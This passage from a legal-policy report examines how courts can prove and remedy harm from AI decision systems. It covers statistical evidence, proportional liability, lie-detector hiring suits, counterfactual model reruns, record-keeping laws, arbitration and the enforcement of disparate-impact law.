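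The main argument for proportional liability is deterrence. Suppose the brokerage could prevent $1 million of harm by spending $600,000 to fix its chatbot. Under the ordinary rule it would save money by leaving the chatbot alone, but under proportional liability it would pay for the fix. Liability for any exposure would also lead it to fix the chatbot, but it might then spend $3 million to prevent $1 million of harm, or withdraw a chatbot that does more good than harm.

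Courts have been reluctant to adopt the idea. As Porat and Posner, in *Aggregation and Law*, explain, they generally refuse even to combine one person's weak claims. A plaintiff with two independent claims, each 40% likely to be valid, will usually lose, although the chance that at least one is valid is

1 − 0.6² = 64%

By the same reasoning, if 20 of the brokerage's customers each had an independent 20% chance of having been wronged, the chance that the firm wronged at least one of them would be about 99%, but all 20 would still lose their cases.

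Porat and Posner found numerous exceptions to this rule, and Gifford (2006) notes that courts sometimes, but inconsistently, let victims of mass-produced products recover without individual proof of causation. The best-known example is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), brought by women who blamed their injuries on DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, but could not tell which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court held that each manufacturer could be liable in proportion to its market share. The case is only a partial precedent for the brokerage's customers, who know which company gave the bad advice but not which of them the advice harmed.

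The obvious objection is that, as with an equal split among the lender's applicants, most of the money, $800,000 of the $1 million, goes to customers who lost nothing. Wilf-Townsend accepts this because the alternative may be that nobody gets anything. As with the averages in the Marcos case, that answer is less satisfying when the loss is as serious as a death. To avoid paying unharmed customers, a court could give the money to a related charity (a *cy près* award), but then the victims would get nothing either.

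Proportional liability also makes damages depend heavily on the experts' baseline, so each side would have good reason to fight over small changes in it. If the estimate of 4,000 lawful recommendations could be off by 300 either way, the brokerage owes between $700,000 and $1.3 million. Under the ordinary rule this uncertainty would not matter, because the wrongful share would stay far below half.

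Wilf-Townsend suggests that legislators could write proportional liability into new AI laws. But in federal court, every class member needs standing to recover damages, and by the plaintiffs' own evidence, 80% of the customers lost no money. Legislators could define the injury as receiving disloyal advice, which resembles a wrong that courts have long recognized. That would give the customers a better argument for standing, though a court could still reject it. State courts do not have to follow the federal standing rule.

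Proportional liability also assumes that the company harmed some individuals, even if nobody can name them. That may not be true of what Wilf-Townsend calls an "aggregate wrong". Suppose a company unlawfully trains a language model on books by a large group of obscure authors. It would have earned just as much if it had left out any one author's book, but nobody would have bought the model if it had left out the whole group's. An author who sues for the profits made from her book has no claim, because her book added none. Courts would need a new kind of liability, or a more flexible use of existing remedies, to let the authors recover.

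### Gatecrashers and blue buses

Many philosophers and judges have a more basic objection to statistical proof. They doubt that a plaintiff should win merely because the odds favor her, as every customer would if 60% of the recommendations were wrongful.

In a famous 1977 example, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo organizer who counts 1,000 people in the seats but knows that only 499 paid. He picks a spectator and sues her for the price of a ticket. With no other evidence, the chance that she sneaked in is 50.1%, so he should win under the "more likely than not" rule. He could win against all the others in the same way, including the 499 who paid. Most people think he should lose every suit.

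A Massachusetts court faced a similar problem in *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945). Mrs. Smith could show that a carelessly driven bus on Main Street had harmed her, and that the defendant was the only company with a franchise to run a bus line there. The court said this evidence perhaps made "the mathematical chances somewhat favor" her claim, but was not enough because the bus could have belonged to somebody else.

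The case inspired a puzzle about a Blue Bus Company. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two versions. In one, an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time says that a blue bus caused the accident. In the other, nobody saw the bus clearly, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. A court will accept the eyewitness testimony but usually reject the market-share evidence, although the company is equally likely to be responsible in both versions. According to Ross, psychologists have found that people who are not philosophers make the same distinction.

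Some scholars think this distinction is a mistake. Shaviro argues in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice* that if there is an 80% chance the defendant is responsible, a verdict for the injured person minimizes the risk of injustice. If courts rejected every such claim, they would be wrong four times out of five. Judges have not been entirely consistent either. In *Kaminsky v. Hertz Corp.* (1980), a Michigan court held Hertz responsible for damage caused by a yellow truck with its logo, because the company owned 90% of such trucks. But the logo was evidence about that particular truck, since Hertz's ownership of the truck would explain the logo.

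Thomson draws a similar distinction in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986). She believes people want evidence with a suitable causal connection to the fact in dispute. In her example, a cab causes an accident in a town with two taxi firms, and Red Cab owns six of every ten cabs. If a witness says the cab looked red, its being red would explain why the witness thinks so. If Red Cab's drivers had been at a drunken party that evening, the party would help explain why one of them crashed. Red Cab's share of the cabs neither caused the accident nor resulted from it. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare summarize her conclusion as the view that a correct verdict should not be "just luck".

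Enoch and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. Someone with a one-in-a-million lottery ticket can be almost certain that she has lost, but she doesn't know it before she checks the result, because she would believe the same thing if she had won. Once she reads the winning numbers in a newspaper, she knows, because the newspaper would probably have printed different numbers had she won. The Blue Bus Company's 70% share of the buses is like the lottery odds, since it would be the same whoever caused the accident. An eyewitness report is like the newspaper, since the witness would probably have described the bus differently had it belonged to another company.

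*Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* argues that whether statistical evidence gives judges knowledge does not settle what courts should do, because a legal system has more important goals. It criticizes the contrary view as "knowledge-fetishism". Its practical argument is about incentives. If a rodeo organizer can use statistics about the crowd to win against a spectator whether or not she paid, the threat of a lawsuit gives her no reason to buy a ticket. This argument is more persuasive than an appeal to knowledge, because liability is partly meant to change how people behave.

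### When the defendant's own policy is on trial

These objections are much weaker if the question is whether the brokerage's chatbot favors the firm. The chatbot's design causes the surplus of costly recommendations, so the surplus has the causal connection that Thomson wants. She gives a similar example. If the racial makeup of an employer's workforce differs widely from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both the difference and the rejection of a particular applicant. She therefore counts those statistics as individualized evidence.

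The evidence also passes the sensitivity test, because a chatbot that served its customers would probably not have produced the surplus. It also gives the firm a useful incentive to change the design, since doing so can avoid liability.

This works only if the figures describe the defendant's own system. Proof that 70% of brokerages use disloyal chatbots would be no stronger against one brokerage than market share is against the Blue Bus Company. The expert would also have to rule out innocent explanations for the surplus. If the firm's customers are richer or more willing to take risks than the people in the market surveys, a lawful chatbot might have recommended the costlier product just as often.

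But the objections apply again when a single customer asks for her $1,000. The overall rate would be the same whether the chatbot wrongly steered her or she would have received the recommendation anyway. If the wrongful share is 60% and all 5,000 customers win, the firm pays for 2,000 losses it did not cause.

An example from Thomson suggests that the lack of individual proof matters even when the firm is guilty of something, because being guilty of one thing does not make a person responsible for another. Two men independently shoot at a third, one with 95 pellets and the other with five, and a single pellet kills him. The first man certainly attempted murder, and there is a 95% chance that he committed it. She expects most people still to be uneasy about convicting him of murder on the numbers alone.

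Proportional liability largely avoids this unfairness to the defendant. If the estimate is sound, the brokerage pays for as many losses as it caused, and the statistics determine only how the customers share the money. A customer who lost nothing is hardly wronged by receiving $200. The real victims can complain that they recover only part of their losses, but they would otherwise get nothing when the wrongful share is 20%.

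A stricter view of civil law would still reject the payments. *Liability for Possible Wrongs* argues that the ordinary standard of proof requires at least a minimal belief, based on evidence about the particular occasion, that the disputed fact happened. No customer could meet that requirement with a 20% chance of having been harmed, however accurate the total is. Someone who holds this view could still support a government fine of $1 million, which would deter the brokerage without anyone having to decide which customers it harmed.

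### Laws against using the tool at all

Legislators can avoid the problem by banning the use of a tool outright. Then, as with Robodebt's averaged debts, nobody has to count the wrong decisions. *Baker v. CVS* tested this approach under a Massachusetts law that bars employers from giving job applicants lie detector tests. The law covers any "device, mechanism, instrument or written examination" used to help detect deception or assess honesty.

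FindLaw's *Baker v. CVS Health Corporation* sets out the allegations. Brendan Baker applied to the pharmacy chain for a supply-chain job in about January 2021. CVS had him record a video interview through HireVue, which asked applicants questions such as "What does integrity mean to you?" Affectiva's software analyzed applicants' facial expressions, eye contact and voices. HireVue, which had advertised that its technology could help with "lie detection", then gave CVS a score for each applicant.

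Baker wanted to represent everyone who had taken the interview for a job in Massachusetts. On his theory, CVS had broken the law each time it gave someone the interview, regardless of the person's score or whether they got the job. So nobody would have had to work out whom CVS would have hired with a different tool. The applicants could all have relied on the same evidence about how the interview worked, and CVS's records could have shown who took it.

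Baker also complained that CVS's application form lacked a notice about lie detectors that the law requires. In February 2024, Judge Patti Saris refused to dismiss this claim. She held that Baker had standing because he might have looked at the interview more critically if he had seen the notice. She added that applicants who never took the interview "may well be in a different boat". CVS had not asked her to dismiss the lie detector claim. Legal Dive reported a tentative settlement that July, so the court never decided whether the interview was a lie detector.

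Other courts have since considered that question. Mozart Saint Cyr sued the bank JPMorgan Chase over its use of HireVue interviews, and Judge Brian Murphy dismissed his lie detector claim in October 2025. According to Fisher Phillips' *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal Lie Detection?*, the judge held that the employer had to use the tool to detect lies, not just use a tool capable of detecting them. The First Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts, heard the case in July. Cullen (2026) reported in *1st Circ. Skeptical That JPMorgan AI Tool Broke Mass. Law* that the judges appeared doubtful of the claim.

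This reading makes such claims harder to win, but not necessarily harder to bring as a class action. An employer's internal emails and its vendor's sales material could show a tool's purpose for every applicant at once. The main difficulty is obtaining that evidence, because applicants need a plausible account of the employer's purpose before they can demand its documents.

In February 2026, two judges reached different results in cases about written job assessments. One dismissed a proposed class action against AT&T, rejecting the argument that an instruction to answer honestly turned an assessment into a lie detector test (Manganis, 2026, *AT&T Wins Toss Of Job-Seeker's 'Lie Detector' Claims*). Later that month, Judge William Young let a claim against Amazon continue. HR Dive reports that the applicant relied on Amazon's statement that it looks for "suspicious" responses, including attempts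 to fabricate. That statement is better evidence of purpose than an instruction to be honest, though a tool that catches plagiarism may not reveal much about whether a person is telling the truth about herself.

Proof that a company broke the law may not be enough for a claim to succeed. Without a valid lie detector claim, Saint Cyr lacked standing in federal court to sue over JPMorgan's missing notice, so Murphy sent that claim to a state court. State courts may also reject such claims. New England Biz Law Update's *Job applicants can't sue over lie detector violation* (2025) reports that a Massachusetts judge dismissed proposed class actions against Nike, Bloomingdales, Warby Parker and Walmart over missing notices because the applicants had to show some tangible harm.

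Illinois has gone further with its law on biometric data, such as face scans. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that people can sue over a violation without showing any other injury. Three job applicants sued HireVue under the law, alleging that it had collected their facial and voice data without proper consent. A judge refused to dismiss their case, but they dropped it two months later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026).

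Legislators who make it unlawful to use a tool must also decide how much each person should receive. A fixed payment of $200 to everyone who got the brokerage's recommendation would cost the firm $1 million, the same as proportional liability when 20% of the recommendations were wrongful, and nobody would have to estimate how many customers the chatbot wrongly steered. But the firm would still pay only $1 million if 60% were wrongful and the harm were $3 million, so it would owe no more for making the chatbot more disloyal to the same customers.

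## What records and tests are needed to prove how a model behaves

Most claims over automated systems need more evidence than Brendan Baker's lie detector claim did. To show how a system treated people, an expert may need to know whom it processed, what it produced for each person, what a human did with that output, which group each person belongs to, and which version and settings were in use. The expert may also need results from a lawful system or a comparable group as a baseline. The table shows what evidence of each kind existed in seven of the disputes.

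| Dispute | People processed | System's output | Human decision | Group | Version and settings | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | Disputed for most who joined | Mostly with employers | With employers | No ages | Vary by customer | None yet for age |
| UnitedHealth | Claims data offered | Sample of records offered | Staff evaluations ordered | Not needed | Code and data refused | Only appeals |
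| Car valuations | Insurers' records | Itemized reports | Amount paid | Not needed | Expert can remove the cut | Each car's value, disputed |
| Michigan | Agency records | Fraud findings | None until 2015 | Not needed | Not needed | Agency's own review |
| Robodebt | Government records | Averaged debts | Not needed | Not needed | One known formula | Not needed |
| ChatGPT copying | Sample of conversations | Logs, partly redacted | Not needed | Not needed | Logs from before and after a filter | Publishers' articles |
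| Meta's housing ads | Totals for each ad | Ad impressions | Not needed | Race estimated | Testers could switch the fix on | Eligible audience |

A claim needs the fewest records when the law forbids a method outright, as with Robodebt. A claim about a broken promise needs records of who did what. In the UnitedHealth case, the most useful would be the predicted discharge date, the time each physician spent on the file and the date coverage ended. Evidence of purpose also helps. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents about any savings it expected on nursing claims when it bought naviHealth. Those documents may show what the company wanted the program to do.

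Disparate-impact claims require the most evidence. In a hiring case, an expert needs each applicant's demographic group to measure a disparity, and the software's scores and the recruiters' decisions to tell whether the software caused it. Someone who claims an underpayment must also show what the correct payment was. A claim about how often a chatbot gives harmful answers requires at least a random sample of conversations from a complete set of logs, with the model version recorded for each one. A user who claims that a chatbot injured her needs her full conversations with it, along with medical and other evidence about her life.

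A company could save most of this by recording the inputs, output, model version, settings and reviewer's action as it makes each decision. Privacy is a better objection to keeping these records than storage cost. If each application took ten kilobytes, the 356 million applications that Workday's customers received in 2024 would take up about 3.6 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive.

### Running the same patients through a better test

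Daniel Wilf-Townsend uses a cancer-screening example to explain how a counterfactual rerun could help a whole class. A company screens people with a negligently designed program, Algorithm A. Algorithm Z meets the standard of care, the level of competence the law expects. A patient has a valid claim if A misdiagnosed her, Z would have diagnosed her correctly, and the mistake injured her.

Suppose A screened 100,000 people, 500 of whom had cancer, and caught 350 of the cancers. An expert runs the stored data of the 150 patients A missed through Z, which detects cancer in 110 of them. Those 110 patients have established the first two points. The other 40 have no claim, because a competent test would have missed their cancers too. Without Z, medical experts might have had to argue over all 150 files one by one. The third point still requires individual evidence, because the same delay can be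 fatal for one patient and harmless for another.

Wilf-Townsend thinks a patient suing alone could probably use this evidence. If so, the evidence would meet Justice Kennedy's test from the Tyson case, and a class could use it too.

The comparison is fair only if Z does not raise too many false alarms. An algorithm that reported cancer in everybody would find all 150 missed cases. The expert should therefore fix Z's threshold before seeing any results, and run Z on the healthy people too. Z must also represent what a competent company could have offered at the time. If its developers trained it later on data from some of the same patients, it may have learned their diagnoses.

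### What must survive for a rerun to work

The company has to keep the scan or blood data in the form A received it. A file that contains only the result "negative" is useless, and a compressed image might no longer show the tumor. The expert also needs the patients' later diagnoses to tell which negative results were wrong.

A working copy of A is useful even if A's original results survive, because the expert can run the stored data through it and check that it reproduces them. If 3% of the results differ, the data may be damaged or the copy may be the wrong version, and the expert should find out which before relying on Z.

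Some systems depend on information from outside the person's file. An expert needs the advertisements that were online that week to rerun a car valuation from scratch, and needs the rival bids at that moment to rerun one of Meta's auctions. A system's output can also affect what data is collected later. A doctor may not order a second scan after a negative result from A, but would have ordered one after a positive result.

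Even a perfect rerun shows only what the software would have done, so an applicant suing Workday would still need evidence that the recruiter used the ratings. If acceptable models give different results for the same person, a rerun may prove the total harm without identifying who was harmed.

### When the model keeps changing

Companies can argue that a model they keep updating is not a single policy, so the people it assessed have too little in common to sue together. Secretariat's *The Class Action Implications of AI-Driven Decisions* (2026), written by two economists at a firm that supplies expert witnesses, makes this argument about hiring software. It adds that if each employer has its own constantly retrained model, an expert may be unable to rebuild the version that produced a particular recommendation.

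When a model has had several versions, the natural approach is to analyze each one separately. Suppose a hiring model's first version took 12 points off the scores of 300,000 older applicants, its second took 4 points off the scores of 500,000, and its third treated 200,000 fairly. The average loss is 5.6 points, but no applicant lost that amount. A court could certify one class for each of the first two versions and leave out everyone assessed by the third. The same approach would suit Progressive's car valuations, because in mid-2021 J.D. Power changed which sales it discarded.

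A company that retrains its model every week will have about 200 versions after four years. Analyzing each one separately would be expensive, but an expert could test a random sample. If all of 20 randomly chosen versions marked down older applicants, at 95% confidence no more than about 14% of the 200 versions did not. An applicant who did not know which version had scored her could still show that it was probably a biased one, provided that no single version handled an unusually large share of the applications. The expert could also test versions at intervals. If versions 40 and 50 have the same fault, and the company changed little in between, versions 41 to 49 probably have it too.

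The argument is much stronger when each employer's model learns from different data, and weaker when the company did not save its old versions. Under the federal rules, if a company should have kept electronic evidence for a lawsuit and failed to take reasonable steps to do so, a judge can order measures to repair the damage to the other side's case. But the judge can tell the jury to presume that the lost evidence was unfavorable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of it. A company that routinely overwrote its models before anyone threatened to sue will probably face no penalty.

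### The homeowners' survey in Huskey v. State Farm

Plaintiffs have to plead a plausible case before a court lets them demand a company's records, so their first evidence usually comes from outside the company. Researchers could test Meta's system by buying ads. Testing an insurer's fraud software that way would require filing false claims, so lawyers who suspected State Farm of treating Black homeowners unfairly surveyed its customers instead.

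The Center on Race, Inequality and the Law at New York University designed the survey with the law firm Fairmark Partners, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. They chose State Farm because it is the country's largest home insurer. The polling company YouGov questioned 648 white and 151 Black policyholders in six Midwestern states in 2021. The plaintiffs' amended complaint in *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* (2023) gives the results:

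| | White | Black | How often chance would produce the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Farm paid the claim within a month | 39% | 30% | Less than 5% |
| State Farm asked for extra documents | 46% | 64% | Less than 1% |
| Three or more dealings with staff | 49% | 58% | Less than 10% |

The complaint calls all three gaps statistically significant, although the third meets only a looser standard than the usual 5%. The paperwork gap is the most convincing. If the respondents were random samples, the 95% range would be about 9 to 27 percentage points for paperwork and about 1 to 17 points for payment within a month, so the true difference in payment could be tiny. For the third question, the complaint compares people who had "one-to-three" dealings with people who had three or more, so it's unclear where someone with exactly three belongs.

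A larger problem is that the survey measured the whole claims process, including the work of human adjusters. The plaintiffs say State Farm has used software since at least 2018 to flag claims that may be complex or fraudulent, and that this software causes the gaps. But adjusters could have caused them, or Black customers could have had more claims of a kind that takes longer to settle. A parallel survey of customers at insurers without such software would have been a useful baseline. NYU School of Law describes the case as the first of its kind to use data specific to one insurer, which is an improvement on industry-wide figures.

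Riian Wynn, one of the plaintiffs, lost the roof covering of her townhouse in a March 2022 storm. So did the owner of the townhouse next door, who is white and also insured by State Farm. Both filed claims on the same day. Wynn says hers took about three months longer and required more documents and inspections. The two claims are unusually well matched, which rules out many other explanations, but a single pair could differ because of one slow employee.

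### What the survey achieved

In September 2023, Judge Virginia Kendall let one of the plaintiffs' claims under the Fair Housing Act proceed and dismissed the others. Under her ruling (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2023), plaintiffs must eventually prove a statistical disparity, a specific policy and a causal link between them, but at this stage each only has to be plausible. State Farm objected that the survey might have controlled only for race. Kendall noted that the plaintiffs had not specified in their complaint whether it controlled for anything else, and that she had to draw inferences in their favor. She thought the contrast between Wynn and her neighbor made the disparity more plausible.

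Progress since then has been slow. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Magistrate Judge Sunil Harjani wrote in February 2024 that neither he nor the plaintiffs knew whether any such tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure." He told the two sides to identify the tools first and postponed class-wide claims data to a second phase. This sequence saves money if State Farm has no such software, but the plaintiffs need the claims data to check whether the racial gaps in their survey are real.

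The plaintiffs also subpoenaed seven outside companies, including software suppliers, but the court put the subpoenas on hold while State Farm sought a protective order. In January 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois (2025) granted the order, though the plaintiffs can ask again. It also denied most of the plaintiffs' motion for more evidence. The two sides were still gathering evidence in February 2026, more than three years after the suit began. The plaintiffs were able to start the case with the survey, but they will need State Farm's own records to win it.

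### When a jury can hear the evidence

A survey or rerun must meet a stricter test before an expert can present it at trial. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the party calling an expert must show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. Since 2023 the rule has expressly required the judge to find that these conditions are more likely than not met. An expert who used Algorithm Z would have to explain why Z is a fair benchmark and how she checked the stored data. The expert in the State Farm case would have to explain how YouGov found its respondents and what else might account for the gaps.

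Rule 702 clearly applies if an expert relies on AI, but not if someone presents a program's output without an expert. For example, a technician might run a facial recognition program and report the match without knowing how the program works. The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules proposed Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's standards to such output, and published a draft for comment in August 2025.

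Comments on the rule were mixed, according to the committee chair's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Some people thought the problem had not yet arisen, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others said it already had, especially in criminal cases. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now. Its revised draft narrows the rule from anything "machine-generated" to AI only, and would normally require an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence. The committee planned a small conference on it for the fall. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

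The delay makes little difference to people suing over an automated system, because they nearly always need an expert anyway. The draft rule could matter more when a company offers its software's output in its own defense. Suppose State Farm had a claims manager present the software's figure of $14,490 as proof of the value of Jessica Clippinger's minivan. Under the rule, State Farm would normally need an expert to show that the software was reliable. If Clippinger presented the same figure only to show what the software had calculated, the rule probably would not apply, because she would not be asking the jury to accept the figure as correct.

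### Trade secrets

Companies often object that their models and internal rules are trade secrets. This objection rarely prevents disclosure, because a judge can order it on condition that only the other side's lawyers and experts see the material. The Alabama Supreme Court considered how widely such material can be shared in a dispute between State Farm and a couple, the Foors, over storm damage to a roof. The Foors had a repair quote for $9,112, and State Farm offered $4,059.

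The Foors wanted State Farm's guides to handling claims. The trial judge let their lawyers use confidential documents in this case and in others where their clients accused State Farm of bad faith over a roof. State Farm objected that this would expose its trade secrets. In *Ex parte State Farm Fire and Casualty Company*, Mendheim (2026) wrote that the discovery rule limits what people can obtain, not how they later use it. But the court required changes to the trial judge's order so that sharing would not harm State Farm (Mealey's, *Split Alabama High Court Orders Sharing Provision Changes In Bad Faith Case*, 2026). State Farm told Rabb that it would have preferred a different result but appreciated the "meaningful safeguards" (*State Farm Must Give Up Trade Secrets in Claims Lawsuits*, 2026).

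The ruling did not decide whether the guides are trade secrets. In Alabama, a company that claims this protection must first show that the information is a trade secret and that disclosure would harm the company. The other side must then show that the information is relevant and necessary. The judge weighs that need against the harm.

The case concerned written guides, but sharing evidence could be even more useful in cases about AI models. If lawyers could reuse the documents and a $200,000 expert study in 100 similar cases, the study would cost $2,000 a case. A model may deserve stronger protection than a claims manual, because a competitor could use a copy immediately. A judge could let the expert run test cases on the company's own computers, which would show how the model behaves without giving anyone a copy. An expert who had to explain why the model behaved that way would need more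 access.

### Laws that require companies to keep and disclose records

A right to see records helps only if someone kept them. Federal rules generally require private employers to keep job applications for only a year. Since October 1, 2025, California's employment regulations have required employers to keep "automated-decision system data" for four years. This covers a system's inputs and outputs and any data used to customize it for a particular employer. An applicant who sues in California should have a much better chance of learning how the software rated her. The rule comes too late for many of the applicants suing Workday, whose case goes back to September 2020. It also does not expressly require anyone to keep a working copy of the model.

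The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including many used for hiring, credit and public benefits, to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but a rejected applicant could easily take longer than that to suspect the software. For most of these systems, the Act also doesn't say the logs must contain every input, so an expert might be unable to rerun a decision from them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for systems such as hiring tools.

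The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives injured people more help in court. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Someone with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. A company generally can't escape liability by showing that the defect came from a later update under its control.

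These presumptions would help a family whose child was harmed by a chatbot, because the directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. Most of the other people in these cases would not benefit, because the directive does not compensate for discrimination or purely financial losses. In Europe, a rejected applicant or an underpaid car owner would have to rely on other laws.

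## How well lawsuits oversee AI systems after deployment

Better records may help future plaintiffs, but courts have already dealt with enough of these disputes to compare the results. The table covers twelve of them, with years counted from the earliest alleged harm. A dash means the date is unclear.

| Dispute | Years to suit | Years to result | Did a court find harm? | Money | Change to the system | What became public |
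|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransUnion alerts | 1 | 10 | Yes, cut to 1,853 people | $60 million verdict, later cut | None ordered | How many reports went out |
| State Farm car values, Arkansas | – | – | Yes, breach of contract | Settlement after verdict | None ordered | Valuation method |
| K.G.M. v. Meta and Google | – | – | Yes, on appeal | $6 million verdict | None ordered | Trial evidence |
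| Michigan fraud findings | 2 | 10 | No | $20 million, plus refunds | Staff review from 2015 | Agency's error counts |
| Robodebt | 4 | 11 | Debts declared invalid | Up to A$660.5 million, plus refunds | Ended in 2019 | Legal warnings, through an inquiry |
| Meta's housing ads | – | – | No | $115,054 | Yes, with targets until 2026 | Formula and five reviews |
| States v. Meta | – | – | No | $17 billion | Limits on children's use | About a week of trial |
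| SafeRent | 1 | 3 | No | $2.275 million | Yes, for five years | Settlement terms |
| State Farm car values, Tennessee | – | – | No, class refused | None for the class | None ordered | Valuation method |
| Workday | 2 | Open | Not yet | None yet | None ordered | Application totals |
| UnitedHealth | 1 | Open | Not yet | None yet | None ordered | How staff review claims |
| State Farm claims handling | 1 | Open | Not yet | None yet | None ordered | Plaintiffs' survey |

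Three of the twelve cases produced a jury verdict against the company. Five settled without a verdict, although the judge in the Robodebt case declared the averaged debts invalid. State Farm defeated the Tennessee class, and three cases are still open. No court in the twelve cases has found, after hearing the evidence, that an AI model discriminated. These are prominent disputes rather than a random sample, so the proportions may not hold for AI lawsuits in general.

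### What lawsuits do well

Judges, unlike journalists or academics, can force companies to hand over material that the companies would never have published. OpenAI gave the news publishers 20 million conversations, and UnitedHealth has to produce records of how its internal board oversaw nH Predict.

Group lawsuits also make small claims worth bringing. If the lender's rejected applicants recovered the full $10 million as a class and the court awarded their lawyers a quarter of it, the $2.5 million fee would easily cover the $200,000 expert study. Coleman notes another of Wilf-Townsend's arguments, that AI will create many scattered potential defendants. One agency would struggle to monitor them all, but any group of victims with a lawyer can sue.

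Lawsuits have put pressure on vendors too, since neither Workday nor SafeRent could get the case against it dismissed by arguing that its customers made the decisions. A vendor that could face claims from every customer's applicants has a much stronger reason to test its product than one whose customers alone are liable for discrimination.

### Where lawsuits fall short

Three of the four finished cases with a clear starting date took ten years or more. A company may have replaced its model many times by then, so the result can compensate people harmed by an old version without making the current one safer.

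The public often learns little from the evidence. Workday's bias tests are privileged, and courts usually limit who can see confidential documents. If the parties settle, people outside the case may never find out whether the system was at fault. A settlement can still be good for the people it pays, but it gives other companies little guidance on what they must avoid.

The most serious weakness is that people have to notice a harm before they can sue over it. Suppose the lender could prevent the $10 million of harm by spending $600,000 to fix its model. If there is a 10% chance that anyone notices and sues, a 50% chance that the suit succeeds, and a ten-year wait during which money earns 8% a year, the expected cost of leaving the model alone is

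$10 million × 0.1 × 0.5 / 1.08^10 ≈ $232,000

A lender that cared only about money would not fix the model. Faster courts wouldn't change that, because the expected cost would be only $500,000 even with no delay. If the chance of somebody noticing rose to 50%, the expected cost would be about $1.16 million even with the ten-year wait, and the lender would pay for the fix. On these figures, a law requiring that people be told when software has assessed them could improve deterrence more than faster trials would.

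### Arbitration clauses

Many contracts require customers or employees to take disputes to a private arbitrator and forbid them to join a class action. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that federal law protects such clauses even where a state's law would have let customers proceed as a group. It reached a similar result for employees in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018).

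Class waivers are particularly damaging to claims that need statistical proof. In *American Express v. Italian Colors Restaurant* (2013), merchants accused American Express of abusing its market power. The necessary expert analysis would have cost at least several hundred thousand dollars, while a single merchant could recover at most $38,549. The Court enforced the waiver anyway, reasoning that the law guarantees people a way to pursue a claim but not that the claim will be worth the expense.

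Whether a clause applies depends on who agreed to it. Chatbot users generally accept terms of service, so a company can put a waiver in those terms. A job applicant rated by Workday's software may have no contract with Workday, although the employer's application form could contain a clause. A government agency that did not sign the contract can still sue, as the Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002).

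Some lawyers have responded by filing thousands of individual arbitrations at once. In 2020 a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with more than 5,000 couriers. The fees were about $1,900 per courier, or roughly $9.5 million in total, before anyone had decided a claim. This can push a company to settle, but it does little for public oversight, because arbitration is usually private and an award does not bind other arbitrators.

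### The retreat from disparate impact

Federal agencies could fill some of these gaps, and they used to help. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) supported Mobley against Workday, and the Justice Department supported the renters against SafeRent. On April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that directed both agencies to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Law. The EEOC also deleted the guidance on hiring algorithms that it had cited in its brief for Mobley.

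The order cannot repeal a statute, and private plaintiffs can still bring these claims. Judge Lin approved the age collective against Workday about three weeks after Trump signed the order. But the government went further in June 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional, as Knappenberger reported in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (2026). In the office's view, the law forbids only practices that show "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". The office would also presume that aptitude tests and similar selection procedures are related to the job.

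If courts adopted this view, many claims about AI would fail. A model can learn bias from past hiring data without anyone intending it, so even perfect proof of a disparity might not be enough. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind judges, who may well disagree with it, though employers can still cite it.

Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the 1978 guidelines meant to help employers avoid unintentional discrimination in hiring. The agency has already revoked its guidance on the use of arrest and conviction records, according to Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*. If the EEOC withdraws the 1978 guidelines, the four-fifths rule will lose its official backing, though experts can still do the calculation.

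Losing data could matter more. Morrissette's *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the EEOC voted to scrap the EEO-1, a report on the makeup of an employer's workforce, and invited public comment. Morrissette argues for keeping the report. Workforce reports like the EEO-1 were among the few demographic records that Magistrate Judge Beeler ordered Workday to produce.

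The EEOC is unlikely to police every hiring model because it files few lawsuits. Littler (2026), a law firm that represents employers, counts about 97 EEOC lawsuits on substantive issues in the year to September 2026, across all kinds of job discrimination nationwide. The firm describes a general trend towards fewer suits.

### Colorado's choice of a single enforcer

States can fill some of the gap, but they differ on who may sue. Colorado passed a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026). The governor signed the replacement on May 14, 2026, and its duties begin on January 1, 2027.

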